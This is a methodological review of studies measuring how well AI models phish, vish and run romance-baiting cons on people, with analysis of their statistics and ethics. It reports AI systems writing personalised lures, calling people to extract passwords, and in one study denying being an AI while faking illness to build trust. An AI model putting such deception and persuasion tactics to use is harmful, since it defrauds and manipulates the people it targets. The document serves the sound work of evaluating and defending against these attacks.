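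A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 human emails, spending five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing. The 95% interval for the 24.2% click rate runs from about 17% to 34%, so this person was clearly better than the model, though by an uncertain margin. The model was far cheaper. Each email took it about 45 seconds and cost about $0.03 for web searches and computing, excluding the labour of building the system.

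Czybik and colleagues regard their click rates for AI emails as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They used small models run on their own hardware, and a week before the first email the university had warned staff to delete anything suspicious. The trusted-sender arrangement would have helped the emails, but probably not much, since the university's security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed those systems to the attacks.

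### Paid volunteers and small groups

The 54% figure comes from a much smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities. Each received a $5 gift card or had the money donated. Participants agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and gave their affiliation and field of work. The researchers had an IRB's approval to conceal that the emails would be phishing and that they would track clicks, and they debriefed everyone afterwards.

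The researchers assigned the volunteers at random to four groups. A control group received a spam email that the researchers had adapted. Another group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves as phishing experts. For the third group, an automated tool searched for information about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. The last group received emails from the same tool, but people could correct the research or the text first. In 2026 the researchers published a journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, whose percentages imply the counts below. (One passage in it swaps the sizes of the two AI groups, but the percentages work only with these.)

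| Type of email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The interval is the range of true click rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the researchers repeated the experiment with thousands of similar volunteers, the automated emails could plausibly get a click rate of 40% or 65%. Even so, the gap between these emails and the spam is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

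The evidence that the model performed on par with experts is much weaker. The two click rates are almost identical, but the 95% interval for the difference between them extends about 28 percentage points in either direction, so the model could have been much worse or much better than the experts. Heiding and colleagues chose the sample size by assuming a large effect, which suits the comparison with spam. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the model and the experts, they would have needed nearly 400 people in each of those groups.

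The expert group also had problems. All 24 recipients got the same invitation to join a research project, while the model tailored each of its emails. In 11 of the 24 emails, a formatting error extended the link over the 25 words that followed it. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The difference could be due to chance, but a large block of linked text is also easier to notice. Without the error, the experts' click rate might have been closer to 40%.

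Only 60 of the 101 volunteers were active, which Heiding and colleagues defined as either clicking the link in the phishing email or claiming the gift card or donation within a week. They suggest the true click rates may be higher because some people did not check their email. That may be right, but dividing the clicks by the number of active people would exaggerate the rate, because everyone who clicked was counted as active.

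### From opening an email to entering data

Neither experiment measured what people did after clicking. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 9,129 employees of a large public university. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, typically from an account that an attacker has taken over. The university's security team sent the emails from internal addresses, bypassing the spam filters, and each link led to a page that asked for information. The team recorded whether people entered anything but did not store what they typed.

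The researchers did not obtain consent. Their IRB decided that the project did not need its oversight, and the university already ran such exercises every month. A committee with members from legal affairs, human resources and other departments approved the emails beforehand.

GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote an email for each of three scenarios: a supervisor asking for information about professional development, the university inviting people to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse, and an unfamiliar colleague offering a job.

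| Scenario | Writer | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Person | 1,541 | 62.0% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse | Person | 1,591 | 36.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Person | 1,520 | 54.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
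| All | Both | 9,129 | 50.3% | 11.5% | 5.1% |

In total, 4,591 people opened an email, 1,052 of them clicked, and 463 of those entered data. In the form of the chain from the start of the report:

P(data entered) = P(open) × P(click | open) × P(data entered | click) = 0.503 × 0.229 × 0.440 ≈ 0.051

More than half of the people who clicked therefore stopped at the form. Some may have become suspicious when they saw it, and others may have been curious about the link but unwilling to give any information.

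The share of people who entered data after clicking depended on the scenario. It was about half for the supervisor's email (329 of 652) and less than a quarter for the job offer (32 of 141). The supervisor's email had about 4.6 times the click rate of the job offer, but ten times the rate of data entry. Counting only clicks would have understated how much more dangerous the supervisor's email was.

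The scenario also affected the click rate far more than the writer did. Switching from the job offer to the supervisor's email raised the rate by 17 percentage points, while switching from the human writer to GPT-4 raised it by about one. Luck also contributed. Of the 34 people who entered data and completed a questionnaire, some said they had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day.

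### Why one experiment finds 10% and another 54%

The 10% at Braunschweig and the 54% among volunteers are both for emails personalised by a model. Recruitment probably explains much of the gap. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails, some of them for a gift card, and were not warned about phishing. The Braunschweig employees had not signed up, and their university had just told them to watch for suspicious emails. Even the adapted spam had a 12% click rate among the volunteers, when Heiding and colleagues had predicted less than 5%, although three clicks are weak evidence.

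The experiments differ much less when each personalised email is compared with a generic one in the same experiment than when only raw click rates are compared. The automated emails had 4.7 times the click rate of spam among the volunteers, while personalised emails had about 1.8 times the click rate of generic ones among Braunschweig staff with public profiles. The 4.7 figure is very imprecise because so few people clicked on the spam.

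The tool also had better data about the volunteers. Because they had stated their affiliation and field, it could easily tell them apart from other people with the same name, and 88% of its profiles were accurate and useful. The system at Braunschweig started from only an email address and sometimes mixed up people with similar names. A criminal with a list of stolen addresses is in roughly the same position, while one who has bought a database of names, employers and job titles is closer to the position of Heiding and colleagues.

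The lure also suited the volunteers. They were mostly students and researchers, and both the experts and the model offered them research opportunities. One volunteer wrote that they were looking for a job and had a background in the right subject. A university employee in payroll or building maintenance has less reason to care about a conference invitation. As the supervisor's email shows, the right lure can more than quadruple the click rate even when the writer is no more skilled.

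Spam filters do not explain the gap, since they would have pushed it in the other direction. The Braunschweig emails were guaranteed to get through, while those of Heiding and colleagues had to pass ordinary commercial filters. The researchers reduced this obstacle by testing emails beforehand and changing or dropping spam messages that the filters blocked, so the control group received a milder version of real spam. Including the blocked messages might have favoured the model more, because the filters blocked none of its emails.

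An evaluator who wants to compare a new model with an old one should send both models' emails to the same population at the same time, because a rate measured at another university could differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Whether models write as well as people

Emails written by a model did clearly worse than a person's at Braunschweig, about as well as experts' among the volunteers, and as well or slightly better in the lateral phishing experiment. The human baseline was different in each experiment. The researcher at Braunschweig wrote a separate email for each recipient, using the same public information that the model had. Heiding and colleagues wrote one email for everyone in their expert group, so they compared a good general lure with individually tailored emails. This comparison provides little evidence about whether a model or an expert would write better lures with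 equal information.

Bethany and colleagues gave GPT-4 and a professional communicator the same instructions, then edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of writing style, but it also removes much of what might make a skilled attacker better than a model, such as choosing a story that the recipient will believe. The professional was also not an experienced phisher.

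GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 12.2%, compared with 10.9% for the person's. Bethany and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, but the test statistic they report, 1.84, is just below the usual threshold for a two-sided test. Almost all of the difference comes from the eclipse email. More than 9,000 people took part, but they saw only three pairs of texts, and a different draft about eclipse glasses might have reversed the result. The large number of recipients gives a precise estimate of how these six emails performed, but much less information about how GPT-4's emails compare with a person's in general. A stronger design would have several people and several runs of the model write emails on each topic, and would treat the emails, as well as the recipients, as a sample.

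The models also differed. Czybik and colleagues used open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, while Heiding and colleagues used models among the best available in 2024. Both sets are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a poor result for either is weak evidence that current models would also do poorly.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have closed the gap with people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with 112 participants, reported click rates of 30% to 44% for GPT-4's emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed with a set of psychological rules. In the later experiment, the model's and the experts' emails both had click rates of 54%. But the gap closed partly because the human rate fell 15 to 25 percentage points, and the participants and emails were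 different, so better models may not be the whole explanation.

Commercial data shows a similar trend. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Hoxhunt found that AI-written spear phishing was 31% less effective than its human experts' emails in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt measured effectiveness by clicks. It repeated the comparison over time, which is better evidence of a trend than two unrelated experiments. But Hoxhunt sells protection against phishing, so it benefits if customers think the threat is growing.

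### What a click measures

A click shows that an email reached someone who was willing to follow its link. In the chain of steps, it covers contact and the start of a reply. This may be nearly all an attacker needs if opening the page is enough to infect the computer. When the attack requires a password, a click is only a proxy outcome, and the lateral phishing experiment shows that it can be a poor one.

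Data entry is closer to the harm but does not always lead to it. Bethany and colleagues did not store what people typed, so they could not tell real passwords from ones that suspicious employees had made up. The Indiana researchers could, because they checked each password against the university's login system, but this required them to handle working credentials. Even a real password may be useless to an attacker if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone.

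Estimates of the danger of phishing depend on how often a click leads to a loss. To calculate how profitable phishing is, Heiding and colleagues needed the probability that a click earns the attacker money. They found no credible estimate, so they used the rates at which clicks lead to sales in legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry. Their revenue estimates therefore vary thirteenfold, even without counting uncertainty about the click rate.

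Counting clicks also misses people who hinder the attacker by reporting the email. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed, recipients reported 5.6% of the emails as suspicious. A single early report can lead a security team to block the sender and delete the email from every inbox. An email that gets many clicks and many quick reports could therefore do less damage than one that gets fewer clicks but no reports. Experiments should record who reported the email and when, as well as who clicked.

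Asking people whether an email looks convincing cannot replace any of these measures. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collects such judgments but treats them as separate from behaviour in the field. However, some researchers think sending personalised phishing emails to real targets is hard to justify. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites these ethical concerns as a reason for asking people to rate emails instead.

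Experiments that send a single email also reveal little about scams that adapt to the target's replies, because the model does nothing after writing the email. Suppose an employee replies to the supervisor's email to ask why the form is on an unfamiliar website. The model never receives her question, and unless she later clicks, the experiment counts her as having resisted. A real attacker would answer her, perhaps with an apology and a plausible explanation, and might succeed on the third message.

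The help-desk caller spends most of his effort at this stage, responding to doubts and deciding when to make his request. A model that writes excellent opening emails might contradict its own story when questioned, while one with a mediocre click rate might be very good at winning back a hesitant person. Running the same email experiment with ten times as many recipients would not reveal this difference.

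## Participants who know it is a test: ratings, role-play and actors

When participants know they are in a test, researchers can use longer conversations and more personal or frightening messages. Participants can rate messages written for them or play an employee who handles an inbox or a telephone, and trained actors can play the target of a long conversation. But people who expect deception are more alert than usual, and people with nothing to lose may be less careful, so the results can underestimate or overestimate how well the deception would work outside the test.

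### Rating personalised messages

*Engineered Persuasion* tested whether phishing emails become more convincing as the model writing them learns more about the recipient's job. Researchers at Brigham Young University recruited 180 employed US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants knew they would see fictional phishing emails written by AI. They supplied their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. During the survey, GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of information. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The survey produced 1,436 ratings.

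| Information the model had | Mean convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The mean rating rose by 7.6 points between the lowest and highest levels (95% interval 4.1 to 11.1). Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest in stated intention to click. Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, which would also help an attacker.

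Participants' explanations show why extra information did not help more. About a third of their comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person dismissed an email about lesson plans because their job involved none. Of 62 comments on the use of email, 58 were negative, often because people expected such a request by phone or on Microsoft Teams.

For emails that mentioned the coworker, 47.3% of people said they would click, the highest rate, compared with 31.0% for emails from a department. But all the emails that mentioned the coworker were from the highest level, so the coworker's name may not be the reason. No email claimed to come from the coworker. The researchers had let GPT-4o choose the sender, whereas a real attacker might choose it themselves.

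In 37% of cases, participants said they would open the link, even though they knew that every email was fake. They were presumably imagining how they would react if they did not know. The percentages help compare the four levels, but they do not predict how often people click. Clicks were much rarer when the Braunschweig researchers sent emails to real inboxes.

The survey still carried some risk. The coworkers had not agreed to take part, and the researchers had no documented process for screening each email before a participant saw it.

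### The Brigham Young study in the news

KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported in September 2026 that AI-generated messages fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. These figures come from *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study of 25 people that a journal published in August 2026.

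The participants gave the researchers some personal details. GPT-4 and 99 students then followed the same instructions to write text messages for them. The students, who had some training in phishing, had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages each, and the researchers discarded about a third of these as unusable. Each participant received 12 printed messages, six by GPT-4 and six by students, about their job, a hobby or something they had posted on social media. Participants ranked the messages by how likely they were to click and marked the point above which they would click. The interviewer did not tell them at first that the messages were simulated phishing.

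With this method, each person judges both sources, so a few habitual clickers cannot make one source look better. Participants placed 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students' messages above their mark. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. The average positions in the ranking were almost identical. The study therefore does not show that GPT-4 wrote better messages, or that the two sources were equally good. GPT-4's messages were about 40% longer, and the difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for length and topic. The students also wrote in a hurry, so even a reliable advantage would not have shown that GPT-4 writes better messages than people who take more time.

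The topic had a clearer effect. Participants would have clicked on 38% of messages about their job, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts. When asked which messages AI had written, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

KSL and the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans about 80% of the time. This kind of count favours AI because it includes ties. In the paper's comparison by participant, GPT-4's messages did at least as well as the students' for 18 of the 25 people, but the students' messages did at least as well as GPT-4's for 13.

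KSL also reported that a message mentioning a coworker is 2.3 times more likely to get a click. That number appears to be an odds ratio from *Engineered Persuasion* for the highest level of information versus the lowest. The share of people who said they would click rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, a factor of about 1.35.

Both studies used outdated models, but their methods can still be useful if ratings predict which messages work in real inboxes, and there is some evidence that they do. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, asked 97 students to rate emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Some of the emails came from an earlier experiment, which had sent them to 158 people who did not expect phishing. The students rated the emails that had drawn more clicks as less suspicious. This supports using ratings to rank messages, but it does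 not show that people who spot phishing well in a survey are safer at work, because the two experiments had different participants.

### What a warning changes

In an inbox role-play, participants imagine being someone else and deal with a set of emails, some genuine and some phishing. Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) ran such an experiment with 117 people in *The design of phishing studies* and told only half of them that it was about phishing. The informed half were significantly better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones.

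People who catch more phishing emails may be better at telling phishing from legitimate emails, or they may just be more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) and *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior* (Martin, Dubé and Coovert, 2018) apply it to phishing. The theory assumes that each email arouses some amount of suspicion, and that phishing emails arouse more on average. In its simplest form, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of email, with the same spread for both. A person flags an email when suspicion exceeds their personal threshold.

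The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well someone discriminates. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the person flags emails readily, and a positive c means that they are reluctant to. If H is the share of phishing emails flagged, F is the share of genuine emails flagged, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

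d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Suppose researchers warn one group about phishing and say nothing to another, with these invented results:

| Group | Phishing flagged | Genuine flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Unwarned | 50% | 14% | 1.08 | +0.54 |

For the warned group, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. The two groups discriminate almost equally well, but the warned group is much more suspicious. A study that showed people only phishing emails would miss this, because the drop in successful attacks from 50% to 20% would look like a large gain in skill. In an inbox with 95 genuine emails and five phishing emails, the warned group would flag 38 genuine emails to catch four of the five attacks, and few people could work like that for long.

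The experiment by Parsons and colleagues had a different result from this example. According to *Phishing for the Truth*, an earlier paper that appears to describe the same participants, the informed group took longer to decide and was better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, but was no more inclined to call an email phishing.

An older result is closer to the example. Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007), in *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, gave 40 people tests in which between 25% and 100% of the questions showed phishing pages. The number of pages people flagged did not depend on how many were really phishing. They flagged more pages after some phishing education, but the number still did not depend on how many were phishing. The study tested education, though, and a warning may work differently.

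These results may conflict because extra care improves discrimination only when an email contains a clue to find, such as a misspelt address. The emails in these experiments predate language models. If a model's emails contain fewer visible mistakes, a warning may improve discrimination less than Parsons and colleagues found, and mainly make people more suspicious.

The BYU studies included no genuine messages, so they cannot measure discrimination. This omission matters less when the same people judge two writers, because their general suspicion affects both. But a warning can still change how large one writer's advantage looks. Suppose a new model's emails arouse half a standard deviation less suspicion than the old model's emails in the example above. The share that people fail to flag would rise from 20% to 37% in the warned group and from 50% to 69% in the unwarned group. The success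 rate is multiplied by about 1.8 with a warning and 1.4 without one, so an evaluator cannot assume that a ratio measured with informed participants holds for unsuspecting ones.

### What changes when nothing is at stake

Playing a role can also make people less careful. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of a bank to carry out tasks on its website while showing them increasingly obvious signs that the site was fake. Participants who played a doctor with a test account behaved significantly less securely than those who used their own accounts. The last sign was a full-page browser warning. According to *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, 53% of all participants logged in anyway, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts.

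Even people with their own money in the account may have been less careful than at home. After the researchers removed a security image that customers had chosen, 23 of 25 people still entered their real passwords. The same critic, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, argued that the experiment overestimated how often people would do this in the real world because it neglected the psychology of taking part in research. Participants in a Harvard classroom may well have assumed that the researchers would not let anyone rob them. Three people also refused to sign the consent form because of security concerns, so some of the most cautious customers never took part.

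A warning therefore tends to lower the success rate and the lack of stakes tends to raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. *Abusing Phone Numbers and Cross-Application Features for Crafting Targeted Attacks* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) reports a role-play with 314 online workers, in which the success rate was 69.2% for messages that exploited a friendship and 35.5% for untargeted ones. In the covert Indiana experiment, the rates were 72% and 16%. Exploiting a friendship therefore raised the success rate by a factor of 1.9 in the role-play and 4.5 at Indiana. The experiments also differed in their participants and in the type of message, so role-play is only one possible reason for the gap.

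### Playing the target on the telephone

Role-play can also cover the conversation that email experiments leave out. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, recruited 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each had a list of public and private facts about the company and received three phone calls from an AI system. In two calls, the system made harmless requests. In the other, it tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number. All these details were fictional. The participants had agreed in general to studies involving deception, but did not know that the callers were AI or that one of them was malicious.

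Overall, 52% of participants disclosed the private information. The researchers gave four successive groups of 60 people increasingly strong warnings. They told the first group only to act professionally, and 77% disclosed the information. The rate fell to 58% in the second group and 38% in the third. They told the last group that the company had already suffered such attacks by phone, and 33% still disclosed it. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, so other differences may have contributed to the decline. Some people in the later groups also refused harmless requests. Counting those refusals would show how much of the improvement was general suspicion.

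The success rate fell by more than 40 points when the instructions changed, even though the caller stayed the same. Any comparison between models in a role-play therefore has to keep the instructions identical, and the rate itself is weak evidence of how real secretaries would respond. One participant gave out the chief executive's number in the role-play but commented that their real employer, an IT company, never does so by phone.

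When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that figure. If it is right, at least 81 people recognised an AI caller and disclosed the information, although some may have realised only after the malicious call. These participants might have hung up if they had been protecting a real password.

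### Trained actors

None of these experiments used trained actors. The secretaries were members of the public who had watched a short video. The case for using actors therefore rests on reasoning and on experience in medicine.

An actor playing the help-desk worker would need a written brief. It should describe how experienced and how busy she is, what the reset procedure requires, and how she usually treats callers who cannot meet those requirements. It should also list invented private facts, such as the contractor's employee number, and mark which ones she protects and which she would tell anyone. The brief should also cover what she does not know, because an actor who improvises may give one caller a useful detail that the others never get.

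The rules for when an actor should give in are the hardest part to write. If there are none, each actor follows her own temperament. A strict rule, such as granting the reset once the caller has supplied three correct details, makes the test measure whether the caller happens to meet that condition, and a computer could apply the rule just as well. As a compromise, researchers can give the actor a starting level of trust and a list of events that raise or lower it, such as a correct detail or a contradiction, and leave the final decision to her. If she notes her level of trust after each exchange, they can also see where an unsuccessful call went wrong.

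The actor should not know whether she is talking to a person, a person using a model, or a model alone, because she may treat a machine differently. This is fairly easy in a text chat if typing speed and message length do not reveal the model. It is harder by phone. In a quarter of the calls by Figueiredo and colleagues, the system took more than 2.1 seconds on average to respond, and participants mentioned both the delays and the voice as signs of AI. Human callers could speak through the same system with the same delays. After each call, the actor should guess who was calling, so researchers can check whether the blinding worked. Some calls should also be genuine, because an actor who knows that every caller is a fraud will find it hard to play an unsuspecting person.

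A test also needs several actors. Suppose four actors take 50 calls each, and differences between actors account for a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Those 200 calls estimate the overall success rate only about as precisely as 34 independent calls would (200 / (1 + 49 × 0.1)). With 20 actors taking ten calls each, the equivalent is about 105 independent calls. The problem is smaller when comparing two models, provided each actor takes the same number of calls from both.

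Researchers should check whether actors with the same brief make the same decisions. They cannot repeat a live call exactly, because the caller adapts to each answer, but they can play recordings up to the request and ask each actor whether she would comply. Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it is due to chance. If two actors each comply in 20 of 100 recordings, they would be expected to agree on 68 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The coders who sorted participants' explanations in *Engineered Persuasion* reached an average kappa of 0.75, but only after repeatedly discussing and revising their definitions, and actors would probably need similar rehearsal.

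Medical schools have long faced this problem with standardised patients, who learn to present the same illness in the same way to every student. Schools use detailed scripts, rehearsals and recordings to keep the performances consistent. They also examine students on many cases, because a student who does well on one may do badly on the next. Models' performance probably varies between scenarios too, so a test should include several scenarios as well as several actors. But a social engineering test that uses actors is likely to be less reliable than a medical exam, because a standardised patient mainly has to describe symptoms consistently, while the help-desk actor decides whether the attack succeeds.

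The main advantage of actors is that they allow tests that would be wrong to run on unsuspecting people. A model could claim that the target's relative is in hospital, threaten the target with arrest, or build a friendship over a week. The actor knows that none of it is real and can stop at any time, although she may still find it unpleasant. Evaluators can also reuse the same briefs to test new models.

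The main weakness of using actors is that the score depends partly on how they imagine a victim. If they all believe that only gullible people fall for fraud, they may respond in similar ways and still be unrealistic. Real help-desk workers playing their own job would know more about how such calls go, but they too would have nothing to lose and no queue of callers waiting. Evaluators could run each scenario with both a trusting and a sceptical brief and report the two success rates separately. If a model succeeds only against the trusting character, what the result implies about real attacks depends heavily on which character is closer to the staff an attacker would reach.

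## Live conversations with people who do not know they face an AI

Actors have to imagine how a victim would behave, so researchers can instead use volunteers who believe the conversation is genuine and simply respond to it. They can introduce the volunteers to a conversation partner, hide that it is an AI, and end the conversation with a request.

### Why an interactive con is hard to measure

Live conversations take different paths, so an experiment with them tests a strategy for choosing each message based on everything said so far. The transcript of a successful conversation records only one path the strategy took. Researchers can't send the same messages to someone else, because that person would get answers to questions they never asked.

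Besides the model, the strategy also depends on the instructions, the memory of earlier days and the speed of the replies, which all affect how the partner comes across. If researchers improve the instructions after the first ten participants, they have tested two strategies, each on fewer people.

Trust can take days to build, and some people leave before the end. Suppose 100 people start, 40 stop replying because the partner seems dull or suspicious, and 30 of the remaining 60 do what the partner asks. The success rate is 50% among those who stayed but 30% among those who started. An attacker cares about the lower figure, because the attack also failed on the people who stopped replying.

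The final request can only be for a proxy outcome, such as installing a safe app, and participants may agree because they met their partner through a study and trust the researchers.

### A week of text messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, reports the most direct test of an AI in this role. The researchers studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months before steering them to a fake investment. The experiment covered the friendship stage and used scammers' playbooks that the researchers had collected while interviewing scam workers.

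The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study, but ten of those 32 withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis. The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online. Each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each partner. One partner was a person and the other was an AI, mostly running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Greenberg (2026) dates the experiment to early 2025 in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*.

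Both partners had made-up biographies and a plan for the week. The AI began by talking about food, hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill to gain sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. Separate software delayed the AI's replies, added small typing errors, summarised each day's chat and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The AI followed the researchers' instruction to deny being an AI.

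On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. According to the paper, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the person. Participants then filled in questionnaires about each partner before learning that one was an AI. The overall trust score, an average of several established scales, was higher for the AI (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about seven out of 1,000 experiments.

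Greenberg gives the average scores for overall trust as 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the person, out of 5. Together with the p-value, these averages imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.80 points for the difference. The AI also scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). Its leads on reliability (p = 0.076) and trust online (p = 0.085) could more easily be due to chance. Multiplying each p-value by five, a simple correction for comparing five scores, leaves the results for overall and emotional trust below the usual threshold of 0.05 but puts the result for connection above it.

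### How the researchers protected participants

The volunteers consented to the logging of their chats and knew that the researchers could not explain everything in advance. An ethics board approved this authorised deception, accepting that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging and that disclosure would have ruined the experiment.

The researchers screened people for severe distress before enrolling them. They allowed only platonic text conversations, with no calls, pictures or links. Software scanned messages in both directions for words suggesting anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the chats twice a day. The human partners also had to report anything that made them uncomfortable.

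Gressel and colleagues sorted possible alerts into three levels, with fixed responses to the upper two. A moderate alert would pause both chats and lead to a phone call the same day, during which the participant could withdraw. A severe alert would end the session immediately and send the participant to campus counselling. Staff rehearsed a severe case before the study began. At the end, participants received a scripted debriefing and could have their data deleted.

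No alert of this kind occurred. This is reassuring, but with only 32 people, the true rate of serious distress could be as high as about 9%. The monitoring also covered only the week of conversation, and the hardest moment may have come afterwards. One participant wrote that they could not believe their new friend was not real, and another had found the conversations "almost addictive". According to Greenberg, many participants reacted to the debriefing with shock or even denial. A message or call a week later would have shown whether these reactions lasted.

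Keyword alerts can catch a participant who writes about self-harm, but they can miss manipulation, which may contain no alarming words. The same researchers ran three commercial content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues. The filter that raised the most alarms flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, and all of those alarms were false, including one that treated a teasing compliment as harassment. The twice-daily reading was therefore an important safeguard, although a harmful message could have gone unread for hours.

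The comparison with everyday messaging is also open to dispute. People meet strangers online who lie about themselves, but they less often meet one who follows a plan to fake an illness on the fourth day. A board should judge the planned lies as well as the medium.

### How strong the comparison is

Gressel and colleagues say that participants complied with the AI at a significantly higher rate than with the person, but they give no counts and name no statistical test for this comparison. The percentages imply that about ten of the 22 participants (45.5%) complied with the AI and four with the person. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the person.

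Every participant received both requests, so a proper test has to compare each person's two decisions. People who complied with both partners, or with neither, provide no evidence about which partner was more effective. The test therefore uses only those who complied with exactly one partner and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as theirs. If six people complied only with the AI and none only with the person, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

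The paper does not report how many people complied with both partners. Ten and four are compatible with five possibilities:

| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the person | With neither | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

The p-value is below 0.05 only if everyone who complied with the person also complied with the AI. That is possible, because some people will agree to almost any polite request to install an app. But a single participant who installed only the person's app would raise the p-value to 0.07. Readers could calculate the p-value themselves if the paper reported how many participants installed both apps, only the AI's, only the person's, and neither.

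The ten withdrawals add more uncertainty because nobody knows how those people would have responded. Counting all ten as refusing both requests would lower the rates to 31% for the AI and 13% for the person and leave the p-values in the table unchanged. At the extremes, the AI would have led by 63% to 13% if all ten had complied only with it, or trailed by 31% to 44% if all ten had complied only with the person. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide because nearly a third of the study's 32 participants withdrew.

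The paper attributes the withdrawals to time commitment or interest and describes them as unrelated to the study. But losing interest in two assigned strangers seems closely related to the study, and in a real scam it would count as a failure for the scammer. The researchers paid a modest honorarium only to people who completed seven active days and the final survey, which may have kept some bored participants in the conversation. This rule also fits poorly with the promise that participants could withdraw without penalty. Paying for each completed day would have reduced both problems.

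The two requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app that it had supposedly helped to improve, so installing and reviewing it was a favour to a friend. The person recommended a puzzle app under another pretext. Greenberg reports that the researchers varied the request because hearing the same one twice might have made participants suspicious. This is a fair concern, but the design can't separate the effect of the partner from that of the app.

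The human partners' skill is also unclear. They were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice, while Greenberg writes that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams. The paper's description supports the narrower claim that the AI did better than briefly trained staff. If only two or three people played the human partner for all 22 participants, the result depends heavily on those individuals.

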